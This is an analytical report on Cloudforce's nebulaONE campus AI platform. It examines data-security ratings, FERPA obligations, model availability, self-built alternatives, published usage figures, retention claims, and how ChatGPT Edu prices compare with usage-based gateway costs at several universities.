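| Level | Examples of data | AI services approved up to this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1, low | Published research, educational content | None now listed |
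| 2, moderate | University ID numbers, ordinary student records | TerpAI, Google Gemini, Microsoft 365 Copilot |
| 3, high | Social Security numbers, student mental health records, disciplinary files | ChatGPT; Claude on one of two lists |
| 4, restricted | Patient data under HIPAA, payment card data, export-controlled research | None listed |

TerpAI used to be at Level 1. An apparently outdated entry in the University of Maryland's software catalogue, *TerpAI*, still lists it at that level, with a daily limit of 40,000 words. The move to Level 2 made the service far more useful to staff. An adviser can now paste in an ordinary student record, but still can't use TerpAI to summarise a misconduct investigation.

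ChatGPT is at Level 3. Claude's level is less certain because the University of Maryland's public *Available Services* page lists it at Level 2, while the later development site lists it at Level 3. The development site may reflect a recent upgrade or contain an error.

Maryland trusts ChatGPT with more sensitive data than TerpAI, although TerpAI runs in the university's own cloud account and ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's systems. Cloudforce's account of privacy would suggest the opposite order. The difference is partly explained by what the reviewers check. One team examines login, encryption, connections to other systems and the vendor's own security. A second studies how the vendor handles data and what the contract guarantees, with university lawyers joining if needed, and a third tests whether people with disabilities can use the software. The location of the database matters for only some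 of these checks, and a private cloud account with careless permissions could easily be less safe than a well-run outside service.

Maryland doesn't explain why TerpAI stops at Level 2. The web searches may not be the reason, since Google's and Microsoft's assistants stop at the same level and, according to the development site, most of its AI tools fit there. The university may have had no pressing need to put TerpAI through a stricter review because it already had ChatGPT for sensitive work. The rating is therefore weak evidence of a problem with nebulaONE, and better evidence that a private tenant alone doesn't persuade a university's own reviewers.

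Ratings from different campuses aren't directly comparable. The *AI Toolkit* from the University of Maryland, Baltimore, a separate university, also rates nebulaONE "Level 2", labeled "Confidential", but on a three-level scale.

### What FERPA requires of outside vendors

FERPA protects education records, which are records that relate directly to a student and are maintained by a school or someone acting for it. A saved chat in which an adviser discusses a named student's grades almost certainly qualifies. It is less clear whether a student's own questions about photosynthesis do, at least until the university stores them under her name.

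A school normally needs a student's written consent to disclose such records. The Department of Education's regulations make an exception for a contractor that the school treats as a "school official". The contractor must perform a service that the school's own employees would otherwise perform, and the school must directly control how the contractor uses and maintains the records. The contractor may use the records only for the purpose for which it received them, and generally can't pass them on without consent. The school must also state in its annual notice to students whom it counts as a school official.

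nebulaONE's design helps with the condition about control, because the university owns the database and decides who can open it. It doesn't remove the need for contracts. If Cloudforce's engineers can see conversations, Cloudforce has to meet the conditions too, and so does every company that receives a prompt containing student records.

Microsoft's data protection addendum has a section for educational institutions, but the addendum doesn't cover Bing, so that section doesn't protect web searches. Separate terms also govern a customer's use of other companies' products (Microsoft, 2025). A university that uses Claude therefore needs suitable commitments from Anthropic.

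An administrator who sets up Claude on Foundry for the first time accepts the marketplace terms by clicking "Agree and Proceed". Maryland's lawyers and purchasing office advise against click-through agreements for software because these agreements are binding contracts, and most contain terms the university can't legally accept. A large customer can negotiate its own contract, but that takes time, which may be one reason campuses have added Claude more slowly than OpenAI's models.

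### Thousands of models, and the few that campuses switch on

Cloudforce promotes nebulaONE partly on the range of models it offers, and some customers repeat the largest model counts. The UNT System, a group of Texas universities, advertises more than 1,600 models. In September 2025, Maryland planned to add more than 11,000 models to TerpAI within weeks, according to The Diamondback. At the time, users could choose only GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released the previous year.

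These numbers presumably come from Microsoft's catalogue, where most entries are open models that few students would want. Some months after the announcement, Maryland's service page listed GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 as additions, with Claude still "in flight". It didn't mention the thousands of other models. On the same page, Maryland asked users to switch agents when they reached a limit and described the smaller "mini" models as better suited to quick questions.

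Case Western Reserve made no such announcement and has probably given its users more variety. It started with OpenAI models, and its guide now also lists models from Meta, Mistral and Microsoft, with others available by special request. The university later added Claude Sonnet 4.5 and updated its GPT-5 agents to version 5.2. UT Austin's *UT Spark is Officially Here* (2025) announced GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, and the university later moved to GPT-5.1 and two Claude models.

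For each new model, the university has to create the deployment, set limits, write guidelines and check the data terms. UNT notes that some features also need further approval and technical work. Microsoft may also lack the computing capacity for a new model. InfoQ quoted customers who had to request Claude by form and hope for approval, even after its general release. Campuses can fall behind while they do this work. For example, Anthropic now lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 as deprecated, meaning it plans to withdraw the model.

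A model on nebulaONE can also do less than the same model in its developer's own product. According to Case Western's guide, only the GPT-4o agent accepts file uploads. Maryland's TerpAI could produce only text files and images, and shared projects and memory across conversations were still on the university's list of future features. Jim Purtilo, a computer science professor at Maryland, told The Diamondback that a chatbot he designed for his class failed on TerpAI, so he used ChatGPT. One failure on an early version isn't much evidence, but it fits the general pattern that nebulaONE gets new features after the original product does.

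The big numbers are a poor guide to what a student can use. The smaller promise of several developers' models through one login has been met at Case Western and UT Austin. This is also useful because a university can replace a model without moving everyone to a new service.

### Gateways that universities build themselves

A university can build this kind of system itself instead of buying it from Cloudforce. Mithun, Noriega-Atala and colleagues (2025), in *AI-VERDE*, describe a gateway they built at the University of Arizona, largely from existing parts. CILogon, a login service for research institutions, lets people log in with their university accounts. LiteLLM, an open-source program, routes each request to the right model and counts usage. Another program, vLLM, runs open models such as Llama and Mistral on the project's graphics processors, and the Weaviate database searches course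 documents. Instructors can see their class's budget, and each student gets a personal key for connecting their own programs to the models.

AI-VERDE follows almost the same sequence as nebulaONE: login, choice of model, retrieval, answer, count. The main difference is who runs the model. During a six-month pilot in 2024, AI-VERDE handled about 110.7 million tokens, more than 99% of them with models the project hosted itself. The remaining 0.9 million went to outside services such as OpenAI.

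Because those 0.9 million tokens went to OpenAI, Mithun and colleagues are wrong to claim that AI-VERDE processes all data "entirely on-premises". The gateway does hide who sent each request, which protects privacy as long as the text doesn't identify anyone. But Arizona's engineers overstated their system's privacy in much the same way as Cloudforce did, because no gateway can keep a question in-house if the model that answers it runs somewhere else.

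If a university keeps the models in-house, students get open models, which are usually less capable than the best commercial ones, and the university needs expensive hardware and people who can maintain it. AI-VERDE's pilot had 78 users, most of its first courses were about AI, and it used publicly funded research computing that an ordinary teaching college may not have. The pilot shows that a small expert team can build a working gateway, but it is much weaker evidence that such a team could support 40,000 students during exam week.

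A college can also take a cheaper middle course by installing a free chat program and connecting it to commercial models, without buying any graphics processors. Bowdoin College's *Manage LibreChat chat history* covers one such program, LibreChat, which students and staff reach through the college's login. In this arrangement, a college controls the saved chats but still sends each question to an outside company if it uses commercial models.

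These alternatives make nebulaONE's privacy look less distinctive. A university with good engineers could set up its own login and database and offer a choice of models without Cloudforce, and it could run open models on its own Azure machines if it wanted the strictest privacy. Cloudforce mostly adds finished software and people to maintain it, which is worth paying for at a college with a small technical staff but worth rather less at a research university that already runs its own computing centre.

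## Usage records from campuses

Cloudforce's three million users are probably entitled users, meaning people who may log in to nebulaONE whether or not they ever do. Owl Ventures' post about the round attributes the figure to 90 institutions, an average of about 33,000 people each, which is the whole population of a large campus. If the figure counted active users instead, meaning people who used the platform in a stated period such as a month, the average institution would have about 33,000 of them, and neither of the two campuses with published head counts has close to that many.

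The sizes of known customers suggest, but don't prove, that the total of three million users includes nearly everyone at the larger institutions. Microsoft puts London Business School at 6,000 students, faculty and researchers, and the clinical research organisation in Microsoft's case study has only about 1,100 people. If half of the 90 institutions were as big as London Business School, they would contribute 270,000 users, and the other 45 would have to average more than 60,000 each to reach three million. Some universities and multi-campus systems are that big, but only if nearly all their students and staff are counted.

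Cloudforce's own wording also fits a count of everyone with access, including people who never use the platform. In a release on 12 November 2025, Cloudforce wrote that institutions use nebulaONE to provide millions of people "with private access" to AI. Thirteen days later, it wrote that the platform "serves" over three million, which can also mean that they have access.

Counting everyone who has access is honest, and it is useful to know how many people could use AI without paying for it. But the count can jump as soon as a university opens the service, before anyone uses it. The company later claimed more than four million users, a total it could reach by adding only 30 institutions of average size or a few big state systems.

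### Two campuses with published counts

The best public record comes from the University of Maryland. The Diamondback reported that at least 3,600 students, or 9% of the student body, had used TerpAI by September 2025, nine months after its launch. The service was open to all of the university's roughly 40,000 students.

The 9% includes anyone who had ever used TerpAI, even a student who asked only one question. It leaves out faculty and staff, many of whom had also used the chatbot, according to The Diamondback. The period also included a summer, when most students had no coursework to ask about.

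Maryland's IT staff apparently wanted more use than this, since The Diamondback described the features planned for that month as an attempt to boost adoption. Part of the problem may have been that students didn't know about the service. One sophomore, who was deciding whether to pay $20 a month for ChatGPT, told the paper that a free version for university students would be "really nice". TerpAI was already free to him, though he may have meant a better service.

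The figure is now more than a year old. The University of Maryland has since added newer models and approved TerpAI for more sensitive data, and either change could have brought in more users. The university calls TerpAI its "premier generative AI offering" in a later catalogue of AI services, but the catalogue has no user numbers, and no newer count turned up elsewhere.

The University of Texas at Austin published the other count. UT Spark, its version of nebulaONE, opened to the whole campus on 18 August 2025 and had more than 3,000 users by 5 September, according to UT Austin's *Fiscal Year End 2024-2025 CIO Updates* (2025). The university's technology department says it supports 80,000 people, so just under 4% of them had tried the service within 18 days. UT Austin started much faster than Maryland, but developers, researchers and faculty had been joining in phases since that spring,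 according to its *May 2025 CIO Updates* (2025).

The same year-end report shows what heavy use looks like on that campus. MyUT, the portal where students find their class schedules, had 49,982 logins on the first day of the autumn semester. Some students probably logged in more than once, and students need the portal more than they need a chatbot. By contrast, UT Sage, a tutoring tool that the university designed itself, began the semester with 529 students.

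UT Austin's *FY 2024–25 Year in Review* gives a larger number, "6K+" users, for the AI Studio, the team behind UT Spark. The number is hard to use because the team also ran other AI services, the page doesn't define a user, and a note at the bottom calls the page an AI-assisted draft.

If Maryland's 9% held everywhere, 270,000 of the three million entitled users would have ever tried nebulaONE. This isn't an estimate of the real number, because one early figure from one campus can't represent 90 institutions. For three million people to have used the platform at Maryland's rate, about 33 million would need logins, or 370,000 per institution. It seems much more likely that most of the three million have never opened the platform than that the typical campus has been several times more successful than Maryland.

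### UCLA Anderson's 485%

The most flattering usage figure comes from Microsoft, which reported that monthly active users at UCLA Anderson, the business school, grew by 485% from December 2024 to January 2025. January's number was therefore 5.85 times December's, but Microsoft didn't give either number. The same growth could mean a rise from 20 users to 117, which would be a modest success for a business school, or from 400 to 2,340, which would be a great one.

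Measuring from December can also inflate growth, because teaching stops for the holidays. If 500 people use the platform in an ordinary teaching month and half of them skip December, January would show 100% growth with no new users.

But the holiday probably doesn't explain the whole rise. For it to account for the full 485%, more than four-fifths of regular users would have had to stay away for all of December. A monthly count normally includes anyone who logs in even once, and the first part of December is usually still term time, so new people probably did start using the platform in January.

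Microsoft gave no figure for February or any later month, so it is unclear whether people kept using the platform. Anderson had built one chatbot for the MBA students' capstone project and another to help students register for classes, and students do both kinds of work in bursts. If one instructor told a large class to open the capstone chatbot, use could rise to several times a small December figure. Comparing January 2025 with January 2026 would remove the holiday effect and show whether the growth lasted.

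The 485% figure also covers only one school. Cloudforce and Owl list "UCLA" among the institutions served, but the deployment Microsoft describes is at Anderson, UCLA's business school. If the three million figure includes all of UCLA's students and staff because of Anderson's contract, it is too high even as a count of people entitled to use the platform.

### Pilots and launches

The January 2026 announcement named the University of Oxford among the institutions that nebulaONE "now serves", but the university's own pilot began in February with "a small pool of staff", according to the University of Oxford's *Projects and pilots*. Oxford's business school had already deployed the platform before then, and Cloudforce was due to start training the pilot teams in December 2025.

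The size of Oxford's nebulaONE pilot isn't given, but the university's earlier trials suggest how large its pilots usually are. It tested Microsoft 365 Copilot with 500 people for a year and Google's Gemini Pro with 240 people for six months. A pilot of either size would add almost nothing to a total of three million.

These trials affect what Oxford buys. After them, the university gave everyone ChatGPT Edu for free, while departments and colleges must pay for Microsoft 365 Copilot or Gemini Pro, according to the University of Oxford's *2025 in review*. Oxford could offer nebulaONE on either basis or drop it. The nebulaONE pilot was due to end with the 2025–26 academic year. The university's undated page *Cloudforce nebulaONE®* still limits access to the pilot and lists applications as closed.

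The University of New Mexico is further from full use. It calls nebulaONE its official AI platform, but the service is still in beta testing and almost no one there has a login yet. The university expects to launch the full service "sometime in 2027" and promises training for every group of users once testing is complete.

The University of Mary Washington, a public university in Virginia, moved faster. Before the spring 2026 semester, it announced plans to open nebulaONE to all current students, faculty and staff that spring, and invited early adopters to write in. The service now runs as MaryWash AI. A signed customer like this one may have been among the 90 institutions in January even if its campus-wide service hadn't opened yet, depending on when Cloudforce starts counting an institution.

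At Mary Washington, a student with access to the platform can also have little reason to log in. Instructors decide whether students may use AI in their classes, according to the University of Mary Washington's *MaryWash AI*. A student whose instructors all prohibit it can still use the platform for other things, but not for the coursework that would probably bring her back each week.

Staff at Ivey Business School in Canada got access to nebulaONE first, and students followed on 23 February 2026. The school had surveyed its faculty and staff beforehand and found that many were already experimenting with AI but lacked confidence, training and clear guidance. Sara Baillie, its head of human resources, said "the barrier was not mindset, it was enablement". The school therefore planned workshops to go with the launch.

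The table sets out who could log in at each campus and what has been published about how many did.

| Campus | Who could log in | Published use |
|---|---|---|
| Maryland | All students, faculty and staff | At least 3,600 students by September 2025 |
| UT Austin | All students, faculty and staff, until July 2026 | More than 3,000 people by 5 September 2025 |
| UCLA Anderson | The business school | Up 485% in one month, from an unknown start |
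| London Business School | All 6,000 students, faculty and researchers | None found |
| Cal State Fullerton | All students, faculty and staff | None found |
| Ivey | Staff, then students from 23 February 2026 | None found |
| Mary Washington | All students, faculty and staff | None found |
| Oxford | Pilot staff, plus the business school's deployment | None found |
| New Mexico | Beta testers | None found |

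Universities rarely publish statistics on their software, so the missing usage figures don't prove that few people use the platform. But each of these customers can see its own numbers, because the software runs in its own cloud account, and a company with strong usage figures would normally want to quote them.

### What people do with it

The most interesting use on record is in Jim Purtilo's software engineering course at Maryland, where students spend a semester building software for real businesses and organisations. They first have to find out what the customer needs. In spring 2025, Purtilo worked with the university's IT division on chatbots that play the customer, so that students can practise the interview before they meet a real customer. nebulaONE's agents are meant for setting up such characters, and a general chatbot with no instructions would be much less useful for this.

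When The Diamondback reported on Purtilo's chatbots, he planned to try them on students for the first time that autumn. He had moved one of them to ChatGPT after it failed on TerpAI, so any student who practised with it would have been using AI in a Maryland course without adding to TerpAI's numbers.

Anderson had its capstone chatbot running within about two months of choosing nebulaONE, and Cloudforce trained the school's staff to build more agents themselves. One of the next agents was meant to take over paperwork from career coaches so the coaches could spend more time with the school's 40,000 alumni.

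Many of the other examples are agents that answer routine questions. At UT Austin, staff built agents for human resources and IT guidance. Ivey planned agents for technical problems and school policies. Cal State Fullerton explored one for its IT help desk, and its library built another that covers opening hours, desk locations and research help. The university's *Library TitanGPT Agent* labels the library agent as a trial. These are sensible things to automate, but people need them only occasionally, so even an excellent library agent could have few regular users.

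Much of the rest is ordinary chatbot work such as drafting, summarising and brainstorming. The campus guides list these as possible uses but don't report how common they are, so it is impossible to say whether nebulaONE's typical user is a student practising interviews or one shortening an email.

### Rivals on the same campus

Most of these campuses also offer their students another company's AI, and Cal State Fullerton offers the most tools. Its *AI Tools* lists TitanGPT, the university's version of nebulaONE, alongside ChatGPT Edu, Microsoft Copilot, Google Gemini, Google's NotebookLM, Zoom's meeting assistant and Adobe Firefly. TitanGPT and ChatGPT Edu both run OpenAI's models and are open to every student and employee.

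Cal State Fullerton's *TitanGPT & ChatGPT EDU Comparison Table*, which dates from when both products used GPT-4o, gives reasons to use each. TitanGPT had information specific to Fullerton and allowed unlimited use, while ChatGPT Edu allowed only ten messages every five hours. ChatGPT Edu had a familiar interface and extra features such as shared projects. The message limit gave students who needed long conversations a good reason to choose TitanGPT, but that reason no longer applies if OpenAI has since raised the limit, and the table is too old to show whether it has.

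At Maryland the products overlap less. ChatGPT requires a licensed seat, departments have to buy Claude for their own people, and Perplexity, an AI search service, is in a pilot for faculty and staff. TerpAI is open to everyone, as the minimum the university guarantees. Axel Persaud of the IT division told The Diamondback that he wanted everyone to have "some base-level of access". But students also have Google's Gemini and a study assistant built by the university, which works inside its course website and can quiz them on the course material.

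At Oxford, where three rival products are already free to all staff and students, nebulaONE would be the fourth if it opened to everyone.

The same person can appear in several companies' user totals. If each company counts everyone who is allowed to log in, a Fullerton student counts as a user of Cloudforce, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google even if she only ever opens ChatGPT. Even if all four totals are correct, their sum doesn't show how much AI she uses.

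Low use of nebulaONE is hard to interpret because students may be using other AI tools. Some of the 91% of Maryland students who hadn't tried TerpAI were surely using the free version of ChatGPT. The university may object to that because it can't control what students paste into personal accounts, but low use of TerpAI isn't evidence that students lack access to AI.

### Why customers stay, and why one left

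Cloudforce's claim of 100% retention in 2025 refers to subscribing institutions, so an institution that renews counts as retained however many of its people use nebulaONE. In its announcement of the round, Cloudforce attributes this retention to the consulting it sells alongside the platform, including help with organisational change and engineers who work directly with the customer.

A university can have good reasons to renew a service that few people use. Under usage-based pricing, a lightly used platform costs less to run than a heavily used one, though Cloudforce's own fee may stay the same. Administrators may also want an approved tool to offer staff when they tell them not to paste student records into a public chatbot, and that could be worth paying for even if only a few hundred people handle such records. Cancelling also takes work, since someone has to find a replacement and move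 whatever departments have built.

Customers can also leave for reasons other than a lack of interest in AI, as UT Austin did. After warning users in its *Service Retirement Notice*, the university closed UT Spark on 1 July 2026, less than 11 months after the campus-wide launch. In September, UT Austin (2026) announced that everyone on campus could use the university versions of both Claude and ChatGPT at no cost. It called UT Spark its "first-generation AI platform" and the replacements "more powerful and scalable".

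The university's technology staff explained the change in a podcast the next day. The episode summary says the university had moved from focusing mainly on access to focusing on what the tools can do and helping people use them well (UT Austin, 2026). This is awkward for Cloudforce, whose main promise is access, because UT Austin already offered several developers' models through one login and decided it was better to buy two developers' own products. The university published no final usage figures for UT Spark, so it is unclear whether low use played a part.

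The departure is consistent with the retention claim, because UT Spark was still running at the end of 2025. But it shows how little perfect first-year retention can predict. If UT Austin was the only one of 90 customers to leave, retention in 2026 would still be about 99%, because the calculation weights a university of 80,000 people the same as a business school of 6,000.

Retiring UT Spark was fairly easy for the university but more annoying for the platform's heaviest users. *Spark Retirement*, a UT Austin help page, said that the instructions users had written for their agents would not be exported automatically. They had to open each agent, copy the text into a document and rebuild the agent elsewhere.

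## Prices and contracts: what campus AI costs

We found no contract or price list showing what Cloudforce charges, so outsiders can't directly check its November 2025 claim that nebulaONE costs much less than every other platform. But several public universities disclose what they pay for its main rival, ChatGPT Edu. Their contracts suggest the claim is now false for the largest university systems, though it could well be true for a small institution that would otherwise pay full price.

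### When paying for use is cheaper

Usage-based pricing saves a campus money when few people log in. To see how few, let F be the gateway's fixed monthly cost, such as staff, and let c be the monthly computing cost of each active user. If a campus has A active users and N entitled users, the monthly cost per entitled person is

(F + A × c) / N

Suppose a rival charges a seat price of s for every entitled person. The gateway is cheaper as long as the share of people who use it, A/N, stays below

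(s − F/N) / c

Imperial College London built its own gateway, dAIsy, without Cloudforce. Its student newspaper, Felix, obtained cost and usage figures through a freedom of information request and published them in *How much are students using dAIsy, six months on?* (2026). Imperial spends about £15,500 a month on technical maintenance and £8,500 on staff, for a total of £24,000. About 3,250 of the 32,000 people with access use dAIsy each month.

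That comes to about £7.40 a month for each active user, or £9 a year for each entitled person. Both figures describe the same bill, so dAIsy can look expensive or cheap depending on which one a salesperson quotes. Building it cost another £40,000, which would add £1.25 per entitled person if Imperial spread it over a single year. People had just over 100,000 conversations with dAIsy between September and early April, so each conversation cost very roughly £1.70 to provide.

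Felix doesn't separate costs that rise with use from those that don't. If, as a rough guess, the staff cost is fixed and the whole technical bill rises with use, F/N is about 27p a month and c is about £4.77. The table compares dAIsy with three prices American universities have faced for ChatGPT Edu, converted at an assumed $1.30 to the pound.

| Seat price, paid for everyone | In pounds a month | dAIsy is cheaper if |
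|---|---|---|
| $20 a month, the usual price of a single licence | £15.40 | Always, even if everyone uses it |
| $1.60 a month, California State University | £1.23 | Fewer than about 20% of people use it |
| About 18 cents a month, University of California | 14p | Never |

About 10% of Imperial's people use dAIsy each month, so use could roughly double, to about 20%, before California State University's price became the better deal. At the University of California's price, Imperial's staff costs alone would exceed the cost of the seats. The 20% threshold would change if part of the technical bill is fixed, but the other two results would stay the same.

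The formula assumes that the university has to buy a seat for everyone, but many universities buy seats only for people who ask. At $12 a seat per month, the price one Californian campus now pays, 3,250 seats would cost Imperial about £30,000 a month, only a quarter more than dAIsy. But different people use dAIsy in different months, and seats for all 8,500 people who had tried it by early April would cost about £78,000 a month. A gateway is therefore a particularly good deal on a campus with many occasional users.

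### Why campuses limit heavy use

Under usage-based pricing, the heaviest users cost the university the most. At the University of Maryland, one person can use roughly a million tokens a day on TerpAI.

We found no current Azure price list, but costs can be estimated from OpenAI's rates using the University of Maryland's *UMD ChatGPT Edu Billing & Usage Guide*. The university sells its departments ChatGPT seats with a monthly allowance of credits, which pay for advanced features. The $100 seat includes 1,750 more credits than the $30 seat, so a credit costs 4 cents. The more expensive seats work out to the same price per credit. In the guide's worked example, GPT-5.5 uses 125 credits ($5) per million tokens it reads and 750 credits ($30) per million it writes.

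If a student used a million tokens a day and 90% of them were input, the usage would cost $7.50 a day, or $225 over 30 days. At that rate, 100 students would cost $22,500 a month, and all 40,000 of Maryland's students would cost $9 million a month.

This estimate is probably too high for TerpAI. Its models are older and mostly cheaper, and OpenAI charges a tenth of its normal rate for reading text it has recently processed and kept. Azure's rates may also differ. But even a quarter of the estimate would be alarming for a university that had promised everyone unlimited use. On the same assumptions, 40,000 words a day, apparently TerpAI's earlier limit, would cost about 40 cents.

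Imperial also sets daily token limits for each person and for each agent. The agent limit is sensible because one popular agent for a large course could run up a big bill even if no student used it much.

With a per-seat licence, the developer in principle pays for heavy use. OpenAI has been passing that cost back to universities. On 1 July 2026 it introduced a new billing model for higher education, and Maryland replaced its fixed price with seats that include credits. Ordinary chat remains unlimited, but each message to the reasoning model costs 10 credits, and each research report after the first five each day costs 50. The guide's example of one user's busy afternoon, with two extra images, one extra report and four reasoning messages, uses 100 credits, or $4.

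ChatGPT Edu's pricing is now partly usage-based too. Cloudforce argues that universities should pay for what they use rather than per seat, but the pricing difference between ChatGPT Edu and nebulaONE has become much smaller since nebulaONE launched.

### The falling price of ChatGPT Edu

The 22-campus California State University (Cal State) has OpenAI's largest contract in higher education. Its first contract cost $17 million for 18 months. Public records obtained for LAist's *CSU renews contract with OpenAI, meaning three more years of ChatGPT* show that Cal State paid about $1.9 million for 40,000 users in the first half of 2025, a yearly rate of $95 per user. It then paid $15 million for 500,000 users over the following year, or $30 per user.

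In May 2026 Cal State renewed its contract for three years at $13 million a year. The system has more than 470,000 students and 63,000 staff, Local News Matters reported in a story from the education news site EdSource, so the price is about $24 a year per person. The contract allows up to 675,000 users, partly because students can now keep their accounts for up to a year after graduating. If Cal State fills all those places, the price will fall to about $19 per person.

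California State University's *CSU AI FAQ* gives the price as $1.60 per user without stating a period, but the arithmetic works only if the price is monthly. The next-cheapest provider offered $8 per user per month, five times as much. The FAQ doesn't name that provider, and there is no evidence that Cloudforce made an offer.

About 47% of Cal State's staff and students had activated their accounts, according to *CSU system renews $39M OpenAI contract* (Torres, 2026), which cites EdSource. Cal State therefore pays about $52 a year per activated account. The Orion, a student newspaper at Cal State's Chico campus, reported just over 140,000 activated accounts as of September 2025, when the contract cost $15 million a year, or about $107 per activated account. Some of these accounts may belong to people who logged in once and never returned, so the cost per active user is probably higher.

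The University of Colorado has far fewer users than Cal State but pays a similar price for each. It agreed in February 2026 to pay $2 million a year for up to 100,000 users, or $20 each, according to Axios' *CU signs $2M OpenAI deal for ChatGPT access* (2026), so Cal State's size can't be the only reason for its discount.

Universities that buy licences one at a time pay much more. Boise State University charges its departments $240 a year per licence. The University of California's Davis campus also paid $240 until a new agreement cut the price to $144 for faculty and staff (UC Davis' *New ChatGPT Edu Agreement Offers Expanded Features, Lower Cost, New Terms*). Each Davis licence also includes 100 credits a week. At Maryland's price of 4 cents a credit, a year of those credits would cost $208, more than the licence. Either OpenAI expects most people to leave their credits unused or it makes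 a large profit on the credits it sells separately.

| Buyer | Yearly price per person | What the price covers |
|---|---|---|
| Maryland | $360 | One standard seat with 500 credits a month |
| Boise State | $240 | One licence with a monthly usage limit |
| UC Davis, new agreement | $144 | One licence with 100 credits a week |
| Cal State, 2025–26 | $30 | 500,000 users |
| Cal State, from mid-2026 | $19 to $24 | 675,000 planned users, or everyone there now |
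| Colorado | $20 | Up to 100,000 users |
| University of California, from December 2026 | About $2 to $4 | Basic models for students and staff |

The Maryland figure is what the university charges its own departments, so it may include administrative costs. Even so, prices vary widely for what is basically one product. A university's bargaining position seems to affect the price at least as much as what it gets does.

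### What the University of California gets for $1.2 million

On 19 November 2026 the University of California (UC) announced an agreement that gives its students, faculty and staff ChatGPT Edu. The agreement costs $1.2 million a year and runs from 1 December 2026 to 1 December 2027, according to the Daily Bruin's *UC signs deal with OpenAI to expand AI access, lower costs* (2026), which cites the Los Angeles Times for the price.

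UC has more than 300,000 students and 265,000 faculty and staff, so the fee is about $2.12 per person if it covers all of them, or about $4 per student if it covers only students. The deal excludes the university's hospitals and clinics, but the staff figure may include people who work there.

The price is less surprising given that the fee covers only the basic models. *University of California Gives 300,000 Students Free ChatGPT and Codex* (Faisal, 2026) reports that people who want the more advanced models still need paid credits, at a 20% discount. UC also avoids the usual fee of $10 per user per month for Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. Faisal was writing for a small technology news site, which isn't an ideal source for contract terms. UC's own release, reposted by Targeted News Service, promises free access and "lower costs" in its opening lines, but UC's FAQ about what the fee includes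 couldn't be checked.

UC Davis's terms support Faisal's account. Staff there get unlimited use of the basic models but draw on credits for advanced ones, so heavy use will probably cost UC extra. LAist's *UC gives students free access to ChatGPT* (2026) describes the deal as "full access" to ChatGPT Edu, which is misleading if the best models cost more.

If one in ten of UC's 565,000 people used 100 credits a week, the credits would cost about $9.4 million a year at Maryland's price less the 20% discount. That is nearly eight times the annual fee. UC could avoid this cost by not buying credits for most people, but they would then have only the basic models.

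Faculty leaders objected to how UC made the decision. The Academic Senate's council asked for a delay on 30 October, and its chair, Susannah Scott, wrote that the Senate learned of the final decision only an hour before the public did. She said faculty disagreed about the merits of the deal. Critics of Cal State's contract focused more on its cost. Martha Kenney, a professor at San Francisco State, said the technology was "not right for the CSU at this budget moment", when the system faced $144 million in cuts. The contract costs about 9% of that amount each year.

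### What Cloudforce charges

Cloudforce's prices are much harder to find. Its listing on Microsoft's marketplace, *nebulaONE.ai Support Services*, offers Basic, Premier and Enterprise support, with the higher levels adding services such as branding, training and infrastructure management. A second listing offers plans that vary with how far a customer has got in using AI on Azure. No prices turned up for either listing, nor did any public contract showing the fee for the software itself.

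Several Cloudforce customers are public universities, so somebody could probably get their contracts with a records request, as LAist did with Cal State's.

Imperial spends £102,000 a year (about $133,000) on staff for the kind of work Cloudforce would take over. That is a rough guide to a reasonable fee, because a university with its own engineers would have little reason to pay Cloudforce much more.

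At Cal State's price of about $19 per person, ChatGPT Edu would cost around $640,000 a year for an institution with 33,000 people, the average implied by Cloudforce's figures. If Cloudforce charged $133,000, the institution could spend about $500,000 on Azure computing before nebulaONE cost more. If 10% of its people were active each month, as at Imperial, that would allow about $150 a year for each active user, so nebulaONE could quite easily cost less. At UC's price, the same institution would pay $70,000, which is probably less than Cloudforce's fee alone.

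A school of 6,000 people, such as London Business School, is the best case for Cloudforce. ChatGPT Edu for everyone would cost $1.44 million a year at $240 per person. Cloudforce could charge several hundred thousand dollars and still be much cheaper, although the school might negotiate a discount from OpenAI or buy fewer seats.

The claim about "any other platform in the market" was an exaggeration unless nebulaONE cost its customers less than the $30 per user that Cal State was already paying in November 2025. UC's far lower price came a year later, so it is not a fair test of the claim. Cloudforce's August 2026 claim to have cut costs about tenfold is easier to believe but less impressive, because a tenth of the $240 licence is $24, which is what Cal State pays OpenAI per entitled person.

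Other gateways also cost less than the $240 licence. Boise State built its own on Amazon's cloud, AWS, with a team of three in six months. AWS reports that the university aims to spend $3 per user per month and is currently below that. It estimates a saving of more than 80% against the $7.2 million a year that $20 seats would cost for the whole campus. Amazon has an interest in promoting this result, as Microsoft does with nebulaONE. The estimated saving depends on the $20 price, which no university should have to pay for 30,000 people. Cal State's $1.60 is about half of Boise State's target. AWS doesn't specify whether its figure includes the three employees' salaries, or whether it divides the cost by active or entitled users, and the formula shows how much that matters.

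BoodleBox, which also sells campuses access to AI, advertises usage-based pricing too, and claims to use 80% fewer tokens per chat than traditional platforms. If that is true, it could save a campus more than a lower price per token would. The claim comes from a press release, though, so a university should test it on its own chats first.

### Cheaper tokens and nearly free seats

Token prices for a given level of ability have fallen a lot. OpenAI charged $30 per million input tokens for GPT-4 when it launched in March 2023, and $5 for GPT-4o, a better model, in May 2024. But the newest models are no longer getting cheaper. Maryland's credits imply that GPT-5.5 also costs $5 per million input tokens, and that its output tokens cost twice as much as GPT-4o's did at launch. A campus gets the full saving only if its users are content with older or smaller models.

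When token prices fall, nebulaONE's customers pay less for each question and OpenAI can charge less for each seat. The comparison shifts in favour of seats, because a gateway's fixed costs don't fall with token prices.

On Imperial's numbers, dAIsy was cheaper than seats at Cal State's price as long as fewer than about 20% of people used it. If the seat price and the computing cost per user both halved, that threshold would drop to about 15%. If both halved again, it would drop below 4%, and seats would be cheaper for Imperial, where 10% of people used dAIsy. Cloudforce can avoid becoming more expensive than seats by cutting its fee or by spreading its engineering costs over more customers, which is probably one reason it wants to grow quickly.

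OpenAI can also lower its price for reasons that have little to do with token costs. Nobody outside the company knows whether UC's fee covers the cost of serving UC. At GPT-5.5's rates, $2.12 would buy about 280,000 tokens a year on the earlier assumptions, less than a third of TerpAI's daily limit. But the basic models are cheaper to run than GPT-5.5, and many people won't log in, so OpenAI may not be losing money on the deal.

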